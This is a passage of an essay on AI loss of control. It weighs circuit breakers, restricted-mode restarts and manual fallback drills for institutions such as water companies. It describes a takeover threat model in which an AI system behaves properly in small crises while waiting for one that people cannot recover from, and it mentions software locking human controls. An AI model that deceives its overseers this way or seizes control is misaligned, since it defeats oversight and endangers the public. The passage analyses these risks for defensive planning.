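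Christiano answers that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may not realise how dependent they have become until a very large one happens. This is a fair worry about a collapse, but regulators can look for shared models and suppliers without waiting for an accident. The worry is harder to answer for a takeover, because a system that is waiting for a crisis from which people can't recover will behave properly in every smaller one. Its good record in small crises is therefore weak evidence of its aims.

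Circuit breakers can buy time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends that a damaged breaker disconnect the AI system and that systems restart in a restricted mode while people check them. But a hospital or a water company still needs people who can do the work without AI. Some measures also need cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says no single party can prevent failures from compounding across many organisations' agents.

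Institutions can practice their fallback procedures. For example, a water company could run its plants by hand for one working day a month, or about 5% of working days. That is expensive enough for a company to skip if its competitors do, so regulators might have to require it. But the staff would learn to run the plants no matter what had disabled the software, so nobody would have to predict the crisis to prepare for it. If the systems had deliberately turned against people, the staff would also need controls that the software couldn't lock.
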